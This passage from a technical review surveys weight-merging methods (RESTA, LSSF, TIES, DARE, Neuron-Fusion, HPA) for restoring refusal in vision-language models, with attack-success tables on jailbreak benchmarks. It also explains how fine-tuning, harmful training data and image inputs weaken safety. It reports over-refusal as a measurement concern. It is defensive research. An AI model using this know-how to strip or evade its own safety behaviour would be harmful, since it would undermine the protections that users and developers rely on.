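For vision-language models, the nearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who concluded that safety tuning and visual training have divergent objectives and can give poor results when combined. That suggests some overlap, but the evidence comes from training and does not measure the angle or interference between two weight vectors. No study appears to have tested how much visual ability a RESTA-style vector removes. A developer could measure this by adding the vector at several strengths and running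 a visual benchmark each time.

### Removing the overlap with a low-rank subspace

If a safety vector contains unwanted parts, one option is to cut them out before adding it. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, do this by keeping only the part of the vector that lies in directions the chat model uses when it refuses. Low-rank safety subspace fusion has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtract the result from the aligned model to get a safety vector.
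2. Run 128 other harmful questions, paired with the aligned model's refusals, through the aligned model and record the outputs of each linear layer.
3. Standardise each layer's outputs and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which they vary and ranks them by how much of the variation each explains.
4. Keep the top r directions, where r is the smallest number that retains a chosen share of the total entropy of the singular values. Layers that spread safety information over more directions keep more of them.
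5. Project the safety vector onto those directions and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

If the columns of U contain the r directions, the basic projection is P = UUᵀ, and the update for each layer is

$$W_{\text{restored}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha_s\,P\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

Here α_s is the strength of the correction, not the mixing weight. The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest directions. In the two-coordinate example, a perfect projection would turn (1, −0.5) into (1, 0).

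Zhou and colleagues compared this with RESTA on text models whose fine-tuning data included harmful examples, a harsher test than Bhardwaj and colleagues used. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Fine-tuning task | Measure (%) | Fine-tuned | With RESTA | With LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news | Task accuracy | 86 | 69 | 85 |
| Classifying news | Refusal of harmful requests | 4 | 51 | 100 |
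| Classifying Yahoo questions | Task accuracy | 63 | 25 | 64 |
| Classifying Yahoo questions | Refusal of harmful requests | 4 | 33 | 100 |

RESTA harmed Qwen2.5 7B Instruct much less. The model's accuracy rose from 91% to 92% on news and fell from 68% to 63% on Yahoo questions. A safety vector's overlap with other abilities seems to depend heavily on the model, so results from one chat model don't reliably predict results for another. The RESTA figures come from researchers proposing a competing method, who may have tuned RESTA less carefully than their own.

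A second experiment gives more direct evidence that projection can remove the unwanted parts of a weight change. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 further to resist jailbreaks. This raised refusal on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 98%, but lowered the model's score on the reasoning benchmark BBH from 68.29 to 20.03. When they added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model, refusal still reached 98% and the BBH score was 68.52.

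LSSF may not separate refusal from vision as cleanly. Its 128 calibration examples contain only text, so the procedure doesn't identify directions that the backbone needs for images. Zhou and colleagues tested LSSF only on text models and leave multimodal models to future work.

### TIES

TIES addresses interference between several task vectors. Averaging can dilute an important change in one model with an irrelevant change in another, and changes with opposite signs can cancel out. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, handle this in three steps:

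1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect signs.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and choose the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** Average only the nonzero changes with the chosen sign, multiply the result by a scale λ and add it to the shared starting model.

Suppose visual training changed a weight by +0.3 and safety training changed it by −0.5. A plain average gives −0.1, which serves neither purpose. TIES chooses the negative sign and applies −0.5, keeping the full safety change and dropping the visual one at that weight. The method needs the starting model and the fine-tuned models but no training data. Yadav and colleagues tuned λ on validation data when they had it, and otherwise kept the top 20% of changes and set λ to 1. They did not test refusal, but TIES beat the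 best competing method by an average of 2.3 percentage points in language tests and 1.7 points in image classification.

Merging a vision-tuned backbone with its original chat model involves only one task vector, so step 2 of TIES has no conflicts to resolve. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024), which used TIES to recover language ability, notes that only trimming and scaling remain in this case.

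That study also used the vision-language model as the base and merged the text model into it, which reverses the effect of trimming. With a threshold of 20% and full strength, this resets the 20% of weights that visual training changed most and keeps the smaller visual changes in the other 80%. If the chat model is the base, the same settings keep the largest visual changes and reset everything else. A developer who copies a TIES setting from another project therefore needs to know which model was the base.

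Trimming a safety vector to its largest entries can make a large difference to its effect. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned text models on harmful questions and answers and subtracted the resulting harm vector from the original chat models. Subtracting the whole vector raised the attack success rate slightly in nine of ten comparisons, while subtracting only its largest entries lowered the rate in all ten. On AdvBench, for instance, the trimmed vector lowered the rate from 19.8% to 12.9% for LLaMA-2 Chat and from 61.0% to 39.8% for Mistral 7B Instruct. It is unclear why the untrimmed vector failed here when a similar one worked for Bhardwaj and colleagues, although they were repairing fine-tuned models, not improving original ones. The full Safety Arithmetic method then adds a second vector to the hidden states while the model runs, which lowered the AdvBench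 rates further, to 6.2% for LLaMA-2 Chat and 24.2% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

### DARE

DARE (drop and rescale) thins out a task vector at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9 and fine-tuning changed a weight by 0.001, the weight has a 90% chance of returning to its original value and a 10% chance of a change of 0.01. The average change is still 0.001. A layer's output sums over many weights, so the random errors largely cancel. If Δh is the contribution of fine-tuning to that output, its expected value after DARE is

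$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\,\Delta h = \Delta h$$

Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, and in some models 99%, with little effect on the fine-tuned abilities. They could remove more from larger models. The method requires the fine-tuned model and the model it started from, but no data. It is meant to reduce the number of weights where task vectors conflict when added together.

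The equation also shows why DARE alone should not restore refusal. It is designed to preserve the whole effect of fine-tuning, including the damage. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on CATQA, dropping 30% of the weight changes. The attack success rate fell from 33.6% to 31.5% after LoRA training and from 22.2% to 22.0% after full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the safety vector alone reduced the rate to 13.2%, and combining it with DARE reduced it only slightly further, to 12.2%.

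DARE can also fail when training changes the weights too much. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning typically changed weights by no more than 0.002. After continued pretraining, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE no longer worked. It therefore makes sense to check the size of the changes before applying DARE to a backbone that has had long visual training.

### Neuron-Fusion

Neuron-Fusion is designed for a vision-tuned backbone and its original text model. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, noticed that visual training changes a small number of neurons far more than the rest. They hypothesise that these neurons hold most of the new visual ability, while small changes spread over many others do most of the damage to language. The method keeps the large changes and suppresses the small ones:

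1. Score each neuron by adding up the absolute changes to its weights, and select the top M%.
2. Within each module of the network, keep only K% of the individual weight changes, using TIES or another trimming method.
3. Restore the selected neurons, either by putting back all their changes ("replace") or by enlarging the changes that survived until the neuron regains its original score ("rescale").
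4. Add the result to the original text model.

A neuron here is one row or column in each of several related weight matrices. Restoring whole neurons matters because trimming removes parts of them, which weakens their response to an image even when the visual skill depends on them.

Yu and Ananiadou tested vision-language models built from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on seven language benchmarks and six visual ones. In the text-model rows below, the original text model replaces the tuned backbone, but the vision encoder and connector stay the same. "Task arithmetic" here is the same as interpolation. The Neuron-Fusion row gives the best of five variants.

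| Average score (%) | Llama 3, language | Llama 3, vision | Mistral, language | Mistral, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-tuned model | 57.14 | 64.76 | 55.40 | 63.07 |
| Original text model in its place | 62.91 | 48.63 | 56.89 | 32.53 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.39 | 63.90 | 56.86 | 63.16 |
| TIES | 62.43 | 62.19 | 57.60 | 62.57 |
| DARE | 56.91 | 64.93 | 55.74 | 63.13 |
| Neuron-Fusion, best variant | 61.89 | 63.90 | 57.80 | 62.73 |

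DARE barely changed either ability, as expected from its equation. Neuron-Fusion had the best overall average, but it beat plain interpolation by only about a quarter of a point for each model, and three of the five variants did worse than interpolation. On these figures, choosing a good mixing weight matters more than choosing individual neurons.

None of these scores measures refusal. Neuron-Fusion should help if visual training weakens refusal through many small changes, as Yu and Ananiadou suppose it weakens language ability. It won't repair damage in the neurons that changed most, because it preserves those neurons' changes.

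Their error analysis also suggests that a badly merged model might appear safer with images only because it has stopped using them. When the original text model replaced the tuned backbone, accuracy on the science benchmark ScienceQA was 0%, and a common wrong answer was that the model could not see the image. Suppressing small changes raised accuracy only to 7%, and restoring the selected neurons raised it to 52.6%. A safety test that detects refusals by keyword could count "I cannot see the image" as a refusal.

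### Tests on vision-language models

The table lists what a developer needs for each method besides the vision-tuned model, and where researchers have tested the method's effect on safety.

| Method | Other checkpoints | Data | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Original chat model and an unaligned copy | About 100 harmful questions with answers | Text models |
| LSSF | Original chat model and an unaligned copy | 500 harmful questions with answers, 128 with refusals | Text models |
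| TIES | Original chat model, plus any other models to merge | None required | Text models (trimming only); pairs of vision-language models |
| DARE | Original chat model, plus any other models to merge | None required | Text models; pairs of vision-language models |
| Neuron-Fusion | Original text model | None required | None |

Lee and colleagues ran the tests on pairs of vision-language models, using TIES and DARE with a safety-tuned vision-language model as the merge partner. Unlike an original chat model, this partner could already process images.

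No published test appears to add a RESTA-style safety vector to a vision-language model and measure its refusals. The closest is *Steer2Edit* (2026), which edits the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. It starts with a direction in the model's hidden states, rather than a difference between checkpoints, and converts that direction into changes to individual components' weights. The model's average safety score on two kinds of jailbreak rose from 73.9% to 98.2%. Nearly all the gain came from AdvLLM, where the score rose from 48.8% to 98.3%, because the model already resisted 99% of the other kind. The average over three benchmarks of general ability fell only from 76.6 to 76.0, although commonsense reasoning dropped by about four points.

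These results show that a weight edit can make a vision-language model's backbone much safer on text with little loss of general ability. But every benchmark in the experiment was text-only, so the edit's effects on visual ability and on responses to harmful images are unknown.

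## How much refusal does merging recover?

No published study appears to have merged a single vision-language model with its original chat model and then measured refusal. The clearest evidence that merging with the original model works comes from text models. In the best-known result on vision-language models, Lee and colleagues merged two vision-language models without the original chat model. One other study included the original chat model, but it merged in two or three vision-language models at once and tested refusal only on text.

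### Text models merged with their originals

Farn and colleagues interpolated three fine-tuned chat models with their originals and used a classifier, WildGuard, to judge the answers to two sets of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates on one set, HEx-PHI, which has 330 requests in 11 categories. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.22% for LLaMA-3 8B and 9.09% for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Fine-tuning task (attack success, %) | LLaMA-3, fine-tuned | LLaMA-3, merged | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, merged |
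|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.41 | 6.38 | 17.88 | 12.32 |
| Medical advice | 38.85 | 4.06 | 12.42 | 11.11 |
| Programming | 11.67 | 4.27 | 7.98 | 7.88 |
| Tool use | 3.45 | 2.44 | 8.08 | 9.39 |

For LLaMA-3, merging removed 92% of the increase after medical training, but only 71% after programming, 54% after reasoning and 45% after tool use. For Qwen2.5, it removed 63% of the increase after reasoning and 39% after medical training. Programming and tool-use training made Qwen2.5 slightly safer on this benchmark, so there was no lost safety to restore. The third model, Gemma-2 2B, stayed below 6% in every setting even without merging.

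LLaMA-3 kept its new skills after merging. Its reasoning accuracy rose from 67.84% to 69.23%, and its programming score rose from 74.19% to 75.32%. Merging also restored much of its ability to follow detailed instructions, which fine-tuning had weakened. Farn and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

Choosing the mixing weight by performance on the new task, without considering safety, sometimes left the attack success rate high. After medical training, the LLaMA-3 versions chosen for DARE and for SLERP (which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line) had attack success rates of 23.41% and 24.26%. The version chosen for plain linear interpolation had a rate of 4.06%, but its medical score was slightly lower. The gap may therefore reflect the chosen mixing weights more than the methods.

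These results make it plausible that merging back would restore refusal on text in a vision-language model, but the weight changes were probably much smaller than those from visual training. Farn and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 8 and stopped after at most 500 steps of eight examples each, or 4,000 examples. LLaVA-1.5 learned from about 600,000 image instructions, according to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*

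### A merge of two vision-language models

Lee and colleagues further trained two copies of their vision-tuned LLaMA-2 model. One was trained on VLGuard, a dataset for training vision-language models to respond safely to images and instructions, and became very safe but worse at visual tasks. The other was trained on conversations about images, which kept its visual ability high but left it unsafe. The merged model took 40% of its weights from the safety-tuned copy and 60% from the chat-tuned copy, the ratio that gave the best combined score for safety and visual accuracy.

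The researchers also tried TIES and DARE on the same two partners, and two combinations involving Tulu-2-VL. They had built Tulu-2-VL by applying the same visual training to Tulu-2, another chat model with the LLaMA-2 architecture.

| Model | Attack success, text (%) | Attack success, images (%) | Visual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA-2 Chat | 10.4 | – | – |
| Vision-tuned, unmerged | 54.4 | 96.2 | 64.3 |
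| Safety-tuned + chat-tuned, linear merge | 0.31 | 0.72 | 61.6 |
| The same partners, TIES | 0.37 | 1.76 | 60.7 |
| The same partners, DARE | 0.93 | 1.37 | 61.1 |
| Safety-tuned + Tulu-2-VL | 1.22 | 1.79 | 61.6 |
| Linear merge above + Tulu-2-VL | 1.09 | 0.98 | 63.2 |

The linear merge nearly eliminated harmful answers on these benchmarks and lost only 2.7 points of visual accuracy. TIES and DARE came within about a point of it on every measure, a difference too small to mean much given how much results vary between the paper's own experiments. The linear merge is a good method to try first because it is a simple average and did at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

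Merging the safety-tuned copy with Tulu-2-VL is a harder test. Tulu-2-VL alone gave harmful answers to 64.7% of text requests and 95.4% of requests with images, while the merged model did so for 1.22% and 1.79%. So merging can work even when the two models were not trained from the same vision-language model, though these two had the same architecture and similar visual training.

The merged model could still be weak on SIUO, where neither the text nor the image is harmful by itself, despite its image average of 0.72%. Judging from the scores of Lee and colleagues' other models, SIUO counts for only about 7% of that average, so the merged model could have failed on as many as one in ten SIUO cases and still got the same result.

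*LED-Merging* (2025) describes merged text models that looked safe only because they refused every request or produced gibberish. This merged model is unlikely to have that problem, because such a model could not have scored 61.6% on visual questions. It could still refuse too many harmless text requests, though, and Lee and colleagues tabulate over-refusal for their Vicuna merge but not for this one.

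### Why the original chat model doesn't explain the result

Writing out the weights shows what this merge did. Let θ_vis stand for the vision-tuned model, s for the change that safety tuning made to it and d for the change that chat tuning made. The merged weights are then

$$0.4\,(\theta_{\text{vis}} + s) + 0.6\,(\theta_{\text{vis}} + d) = \theta_{\text{vis}} + 0.4\,s + 0.6\,d$$

Lee and colleagues' merge keeps the whole visual update and adds 40% of the change from safety training on images. Interpolating back toward the chat model would have scaled the visual update down. In this respect, the merge is more like adding a safety vector than interpolating, which may partly explain why it reduced visual accuracy so little.

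The size of the improvement also suggests that it came from the safety training. The original LLaMA-2 Chat had an attack success rate of 10.4% on text, more than thirty times the merged model's 0.31%, so restoring the chat model's own level of refusal would leave far more harmful answers than this merge did. The safety-tuned copy had a rate of 0.7% on both text and images before merging, so it was already about as safe as the merged model. LLaMA-2 Chat never learned to handle images, so it is unlikely to have caused the drop from 96.2% to 0.72% on requests with images.

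The chat model might still have contributed indirectly. If the vision-tuned model still had the dormant refusal mechanism that Zhang, Li and colleagues describe, safety tuning may have reconnected images to refusals that LLaMA-2 Chat had learned from text. That would have made the 1 hour of training on VLGuard more effective. Lee and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish this effect from refusals that the model learned from VLGuard itself. They had the weights of both the vision-tuned model and LLaMA-2 Chat, and merging the two directly and running the same benchmarks would have been an informative comparison.

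### The repeat with Vicuna

Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model built on Vicuna. They published scores for both of the models they merged, so the fourth row compares the merged model with a weighted average of those scores, assuming that they kept the 40:60 ratio.

| Model built on Vicuna (%) | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Over-refusal | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
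| Vision-tuned, unmerged | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 | 61.1 |
| Safety-tuned partner | 1.03 | 1.11 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| Chat-tuned partner | 57.6 | 93.1 | 24.7 | 61.9 |
| Weighted average of the partners' scores | 35.0 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| Merged model | 0.79 | 1.12 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

The merged model's behavior was far from an average of the two original models' behavior. It was as safe as the safety-tuned model, even though the other model, which answered most harmful requests, contributed more to the weight average. It also refused far fewer harmless questions than the safety-tuned model did. Evidently, 40% or less of the safety change was enough to make the model refuse clearly harmful requests, while most of the excessive caution disappeared.

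Refusal can return almost completely at a mixing ratio that leaves much of the other model intact, which is the experiment's most encouraging result for merging in general. It fits the abrupt changes in refusal that Peng and colleagues found when they varied the weights of text models. The experiment doesn't show whether refusal would return as abruptly when merging with an original chat model, because those weights lie in a different direction.

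Compared with the unmerged model, the merged model's attack success rate on text was about 58 points lower, while its over-refusal rate was 5.8 points higher, slightly above the original Vicuna's 27.3%. The merged model therefore did not become safe by refusing everything. XSTest contains only text, so the over-refusal figure doesn't measure how often the model refused harmless questions about images.

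Visual accuracy fell by 11.7 points in the Vicuna merge, compared with 2.7 for LLaMA-2, and ended up below the weighted average of the two partners. Lee and colleagues describe the Vicuna result as balanced and as support for merging regardless of the base model. That is fair for safety, but a loss this large would rule the merged model out for many uses. The safety-tuned partners had similar visual accuracy in the two experiments (42.3% for LLaMA-2 and 39.9% for Vicuna), so a weaker partner doesn't explain the difference. The Vicuna merge may have lost accuracy by refusing some harmless visual questions, since the benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer.

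### Adding the original chat model to a merge

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, as part of an effort to build one model that handles text, images and video. They used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and three visual models they list as its descendants: Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision. They averaged the visual models' language backbones with and without the original chat model, then tested each merged model on 200 harmful text requests from HarmBench.

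Before merging, visual training had raised the attack success rate for two of the three descendants and lowered it for the third. The rate was 15.9% for the original chat model, 36.0% for LLaVA-Video, 34.1% for LLaVA-OneVision and 11.4% for Qwen2-VL.

| Visual models in the average | Attack success without the chat model (%) | Attack success with the chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-Video | 19.4 | 18.2 |
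| Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-Video, LLaVA-OneVision | 23.7 | 20.4 |

In Zhu and colleagues' two comparisons, adding the original chat model to the average lowered the attack success rate by 1.2 and 3.3 points. Both drops are modest, and the smaller is only two or three of the 200 requests. The chat model made up a third of the first average and a quarter of the second, so a larger share might have done more. The results show no sign of the sudden return of refusal seen in Lee and colleagues' merge. Averaging the individual models' attack success rates would predict drops of 2.6 and 2.8 points, about what Zhu and colleagues found.

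They also tried a weighted merge of all four models. It had a rate of 15.4%, slightly below the chat model's own, and they conclude that merging preserves the original model's safety. The formula is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha_0\,\theta_{\text{chat}} + (1-\alpha_0)\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,\theta_i$$

Here α₀ is the chat model's share, which the researchers set by hand. The other weights αᵢ depend on how far each visual model moved from the chat model. To get these weights, the researchers applied a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1, to the average change in each model's parameters. Such changes are usually tiny. If one model's parameters changed by 0.002 on average and another's by 0.0002, a softmax gives the two models almost identical shares. Unless the researchers rescaled the changes first, this merge probably differs from the plain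 average of the same four models, which had a rate of 20.4%, mainly in the chat model's share.

The 15.4% is still higher than the 11.4% of Qwen2-VL alone, so on this test a developer who wanted a safer model would have done better to leave Qwen2-VL unmerged. Merging can be expected to restore refusal only when the original chat model is safer than the vision-language model. That may not be true of released models that had their own safety training after learning to process images.

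LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision lost a lot of refusal and would have been better candidates. Zhu and colleagues did not merge either one with the chat model alone, so the safer Qwen2-VL influenced every merge they tested. They tested ordinary visual questions but did not test harmful images or over-refusal. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the weighted merge scored 48.11%, compared with 49.44% for Qwen2-VL.

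Yu and Ananiadou and, separately, Dash and colleagues merged their models with the original text models, but neither group measured refusal. Cohere's *Introducing Command A Vision* describes a commercial model made by merging several specialised models, then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to meet "enterprise and safety needs". The merge was again between vision-language models, and the later safety training would make it hard to attribute the finished model's refusals to merging.

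### Keeping safety through later visual training

A related problem arises when a developer wants to teach new visual tasks to a vision-language model that is already safe. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, address it by resetting selected weights to their earlier values after each round of training. They started with a LLaVA-1.5 7B model that had completed only the first training stage and trained it for safety on VLGuard and a second dataset. They then fine-tuned it on six tasks in succession, including image classification, captioning, reading text in pictures and answering questions about driving scenes.

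After each task, Harmonious Parameter Adaptation (HPA) compares the model's new weights with those from before the task. It works on every linear layer of the model:

1. Collect eight harmful requests with images, paired with the safe answers that the aligned model gives to them, and 128 examples from the new task. The developer doesn't need the original safety data.
2. Score each weight twice, once for its importance to safety and once for its importance to the new task.
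3. Average the scores over each column of the weight matrix and mark the highest-scoring columns for safety and for the task.
4. Put back the old values in columns that matter for safety but not for the task. If this doesn't fill the quota, add columns that matter for both, starting with those where safety matters most relative to the task. The quota falls from 15% of the columns in the first layer to 5% in the last.
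5. In the remaining columns, keep the new values after a small correction meant to protect earlier tasks.

The safety score for the weight in row i and column j is

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{\big(W_{\text{old}}(i,j) - W_{\text{new}}(i,j)\big)^2}{[H_s^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad H_s = 2X^{\top}X$$

X contains the layer's activations on the eight harmful examples. A weight scores highly if training changed it a lot and the model relies on the corresponding input when it responds to harmful requests. The task score has the same numerator but uses activations from the new task. A column that changed a lot therefore tends to score highly on both, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues found a large overlap between the two groups.

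The final weights are

$$W_{\text{final}} = M \odot W_{\text{old}} + (1-M) \odot \widetilde{W}_{\text{new}}$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, M is 1 in the columns to restore and 0 elsewhere, and W̃_new is the corrected version of the new weights. The correction removes the part of the update that merely scales the old weight matrix up or down. Without it, and with M set to 1 − α everywhere instead of 0 or 1, this would be ordinary interpolation between the old and new models.

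The table compares the model before the six tasks with two versions after them, one fine-tuned without any protection and one with HPA.

| Measure | Before the tasks | Plain fine-tuning | With HPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, VLGuard, harmful instruction with harmless image (%) | 0.18 | 76.88 | 0.72 |
| Attack success, VLGuard, harmful image (%) | 2.04 | 25.34 | 4.30 |
| Attack success, Ch3EF (%) | 6.37 | 25.46 | 9.24 |
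| Average attack success (%) | 2.86 | 42.56 | 4.75 |
| Average task score | 11.78 | 65.68 | 75.73 |

HPA prevented nearly all the loss of safety. The result on Ch3EF is the most informative because the model's safety training had used VLGuard but not Ch3EF. HPA avoided 85% of the increase in harmful answers on that benchmark. The average task score also rose, mainly because the model forgot less of the earlier tasks. It learned the last task, reading text in images, slightly less well, with 52.36% accuracy compared with 56.60% after plain fine-tuning.

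Wang and colleagues then made the problem harder by mixing 0.1% harmful examples into the training data. The average attack success rate was 58.22% after plain fine-tuning and 7.22% with HPA. Safe Delta, a rival method developed for text models, had nearly matched HPA on the clean data, but its rate rose from 5.02% to 24.26%.

Most of the benefit came from restoring the columns that mattered for safety, which alone reduced the attack success rate to 6.02% in the runs with harmful data. Taking the new task into account when choosing columns, and adding the correction, improved the average task score from 73.49 to 76.62 but raised the attack success rate to 7.22%. The supplement to *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation* reports that using 16 harmful examples instead of eight lowered the rate to 5.87%, with a task score of 74.87.

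HPA shows that a developer can preserve safety by restoring a small, well-chosen part of a model's earlier weights. Merging with the original chat model is harder. In HPA, the earlier model could already process images and had learned to refuse harmful ones, so its weights contained the behavior that Wang and colleagues wanted to keep. The original chat model learned to refuse only from text. HPA also protects against relatively narrow rounds of LoRA training, while visual instruction tuning has to teach the backbone to use images in the first place.

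HPA's selection of columns may matter less than it seems. Wang and colleagues compared HPA with seven other ways of training or adjusting the model, but none was a plain interpolation between the old and new weights. Yu and Ananiadou found that selecting individual neurons worked only slightly better than plain interpolation. A developer could try HPA's selection on a newly vision-tuned backbone, using the original chat model as the old model and harmful text requests to score the columns. That would restore the chat model's weights only where they seem to matter for refusal, but no one appears to have published a test of this.

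## Does refusal restored from a text model extend to harmful images?

The original chat model learned refusal only from text, so merging its weights back in cannot add refusals specific to images. A merged model should therefore refuse a harmful image only if the image triggers a refusal that the chat model learned from text. If images seldom do that, merging can do little to restore refusal of harmful images.

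The first two steps of this argument are hard to dispute, because the chat model had no image inputs and interpolation only scales down what visual training changed. Whether images trigger refusals learned from text has to be tested. The ceiling is also not a mathematical limit. A model between the two endpoints could refuse more images than either, because the backbone may understand too little of an image to refuse it at α = 0 and may have lost much of its tendency to refuse at α = 1.

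### Models with an unchanged backbone

Some early vision-language models kept the backbone frozen, so its weights are the same as those a merge would produce at α = 0. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested one of these models, BLIP-2 with Vicuna-13B, in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives, and told the model to describe the toxic content. It refused for at most 1.2% of the images in any category.

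They also gave three other vision-language models the same content in two forms, as an image and as a written caption. The table shows the lowest and highest refusal rates across the seven categories.

| Vision-language model | Its chat model, captions (%) | Vision-language model, captions (%) | Vision-language model, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 12.3–52.5 | 11.7–51.9 | 0.2–2.0 |
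| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 8.5–39.5 | 7.1–39.3 | 0.0–1.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (Qwen 7B) | 35.6–89.0 | 33.9–88.7 | 1.5–5.7 |

On this test, the vision-language models refused captions almost as often as their original chat models did, so merging back would have had very little text refusal to restore. Yet they refused almost no images. This strongly supports a low ceiling on how much merging can increase image refusal. However, describing a photograph of a beer is harmless, and refusing to do so would be over-refusal. The experiment shows that an image doesn't trigger the same reaction as its caption, but it doesn't show that the models help with dangerous requests.

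### Freezing the safety layers

The closest published experiment to a merge with the original chat model froze part of the backbone during visual instruction tuning. Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14 of LLaMA-2 Chat, the "safety layers" that earlier work had linked to recognising harmful requests, and trained the other 23 layers as usual. The nine frozen layers kept the chat model's exact weights, which is equivalent to merging them at α = 0, while the other layers had the full visual update. For comparison, the researchers also froze the layers below and above.

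| Frozen layers | Attack success, text (%) | Attack success, images (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 25.1 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 21.3 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 27.4 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 26.1 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14, the safety layers, lowered the attack success rate by 17.3 points on text but only 5.8 points on images. Freezing either of the other groups of layers did not help. The original chat model's rate on text was 10.4%, so freezing the safety layers prevented about 36% of the increase over that rate. With Vicuna as the backbone, freezing the safety layers lowered the rate from 58.7% to 47.6% on text and from 97.3% to 93.7% on images.

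The first row's baseline is uncertain because it differs from the paper's main results (54.4% on text and 96.2% on images). Its three safety figures are all within 0.2 points of the Vicuna model's, so they may have come from the wrong model. Relative to the main results, freezing the safety layers lowered the rates by 13.1 points on text and 4.7 on images, so the gain is still much smaller on images.

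Lee and colleagues conclude that the safety knowledge in the chat model is mostly about text. The percentages fit that explanation, but they may exaggerate the difference between text and images. The model initially gave safe responses to only 2.7% of the harmful requests with images, and freezing tripled that to 8.5%. Converting each rate to a z-score, its position on a normal curve, is one way to allow for such different starting points. On that scale, freezing shifted the image rate by 0.55 and the text rate by 0.44. The frozen layers may therefore have made the model about equally more cautious with both kinds of input, while most image requests still fell short of the point of refusal.

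The two readings give different forecasts for a merge that fully restored text safety. If the attack success rate on images fell in proportion to the rate on text, measured in percentage points, it would drop to about 81%. If the two rates shifted by the same amount in z-scores, the image rate would drop to about 67%. These are rough extrapolations from one model, but in both cases most image attacks would still succeed.

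The experiment also suggests that low similarity between the hidden states of the original and tuned backbones doesn't mark the source of the damage. Similarity was lowest in the deeper layers, but freezing them didn't help at all. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a change in layer 8 can lower the similarity in every later layer.

Similarity therefore shows where the two models' processing differs, but not which weights caused the difference or whether it affects refusal. Lee and colleagues compared the models only on harmful written questions. They used no images, and without harmless questions for comparison, some of the difference could reflect a general change in how the model answers. The freezing experiment is better evidence because it controlled which weights changed and measured the result. But freezing these layers prevented only part of the loss on text, so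 changes in the other layers must matter too.

### Why images don't trigger the refusals

The usual explanation is that an image moves the backbone's hidden states out of the region that text occupies, which is where the backbone learned to refuse. Liu and colleagues looked for this shift by plotting the final hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 and two similar models in two dimensions. Inputs with an image formed a separate cluster from text-only inputs. Blank and random-noise images also fell in the image cluster, so the separation did not depend on what the picture showed. LLaVA-1.5-7B responded unsafely to 61.53% of harmful questions when given the image, and to 5.52% when a written caption replaced it.

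They then tried to reverse the shift without changing any weights. For each layer, they estimated the effect of a blank image on the hidden state and removed it:

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{image}} + \beta\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here h_image is the hidden state for the question with its real image, h_text for the question alone and h_blank for the question with a blank image. The strength β was usually 1. The unsafe rate fell from 61.53% to 3.15% with a separate correction for every question, and to 5.41% with one correction for the whole dataset. Accuracy on ScienceQA dropped by about two points in both cases. Evidently the tuned backbone could still refuse these questions, but adding an image had suppressed the refusals. Liu and colleagues tested the model's usefulness on ordinary visual tasks but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the correction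 may also have made it refuse too much.

Xu and colleagues found a similar gap at the layers where refusal begins. They located these layers by tracking which words each layer made more likely as the model read a harmful caption, and noting the first layer at which an apology such as "sorry" gained the most. At these layers, the hidden states of images and captions with the same meaning were much less similar than CLIP's scores for the same pairs would suggest. Adding a caption's average hidden state to those of the image tokens made the model refuse many more harmful images, especially at these layers. This shows that the refusal mechanism works when it receives the right signal. But the added states also carried the harmful meaning in text form, so the result doesn't prove that distance between the regions is the whole problem.

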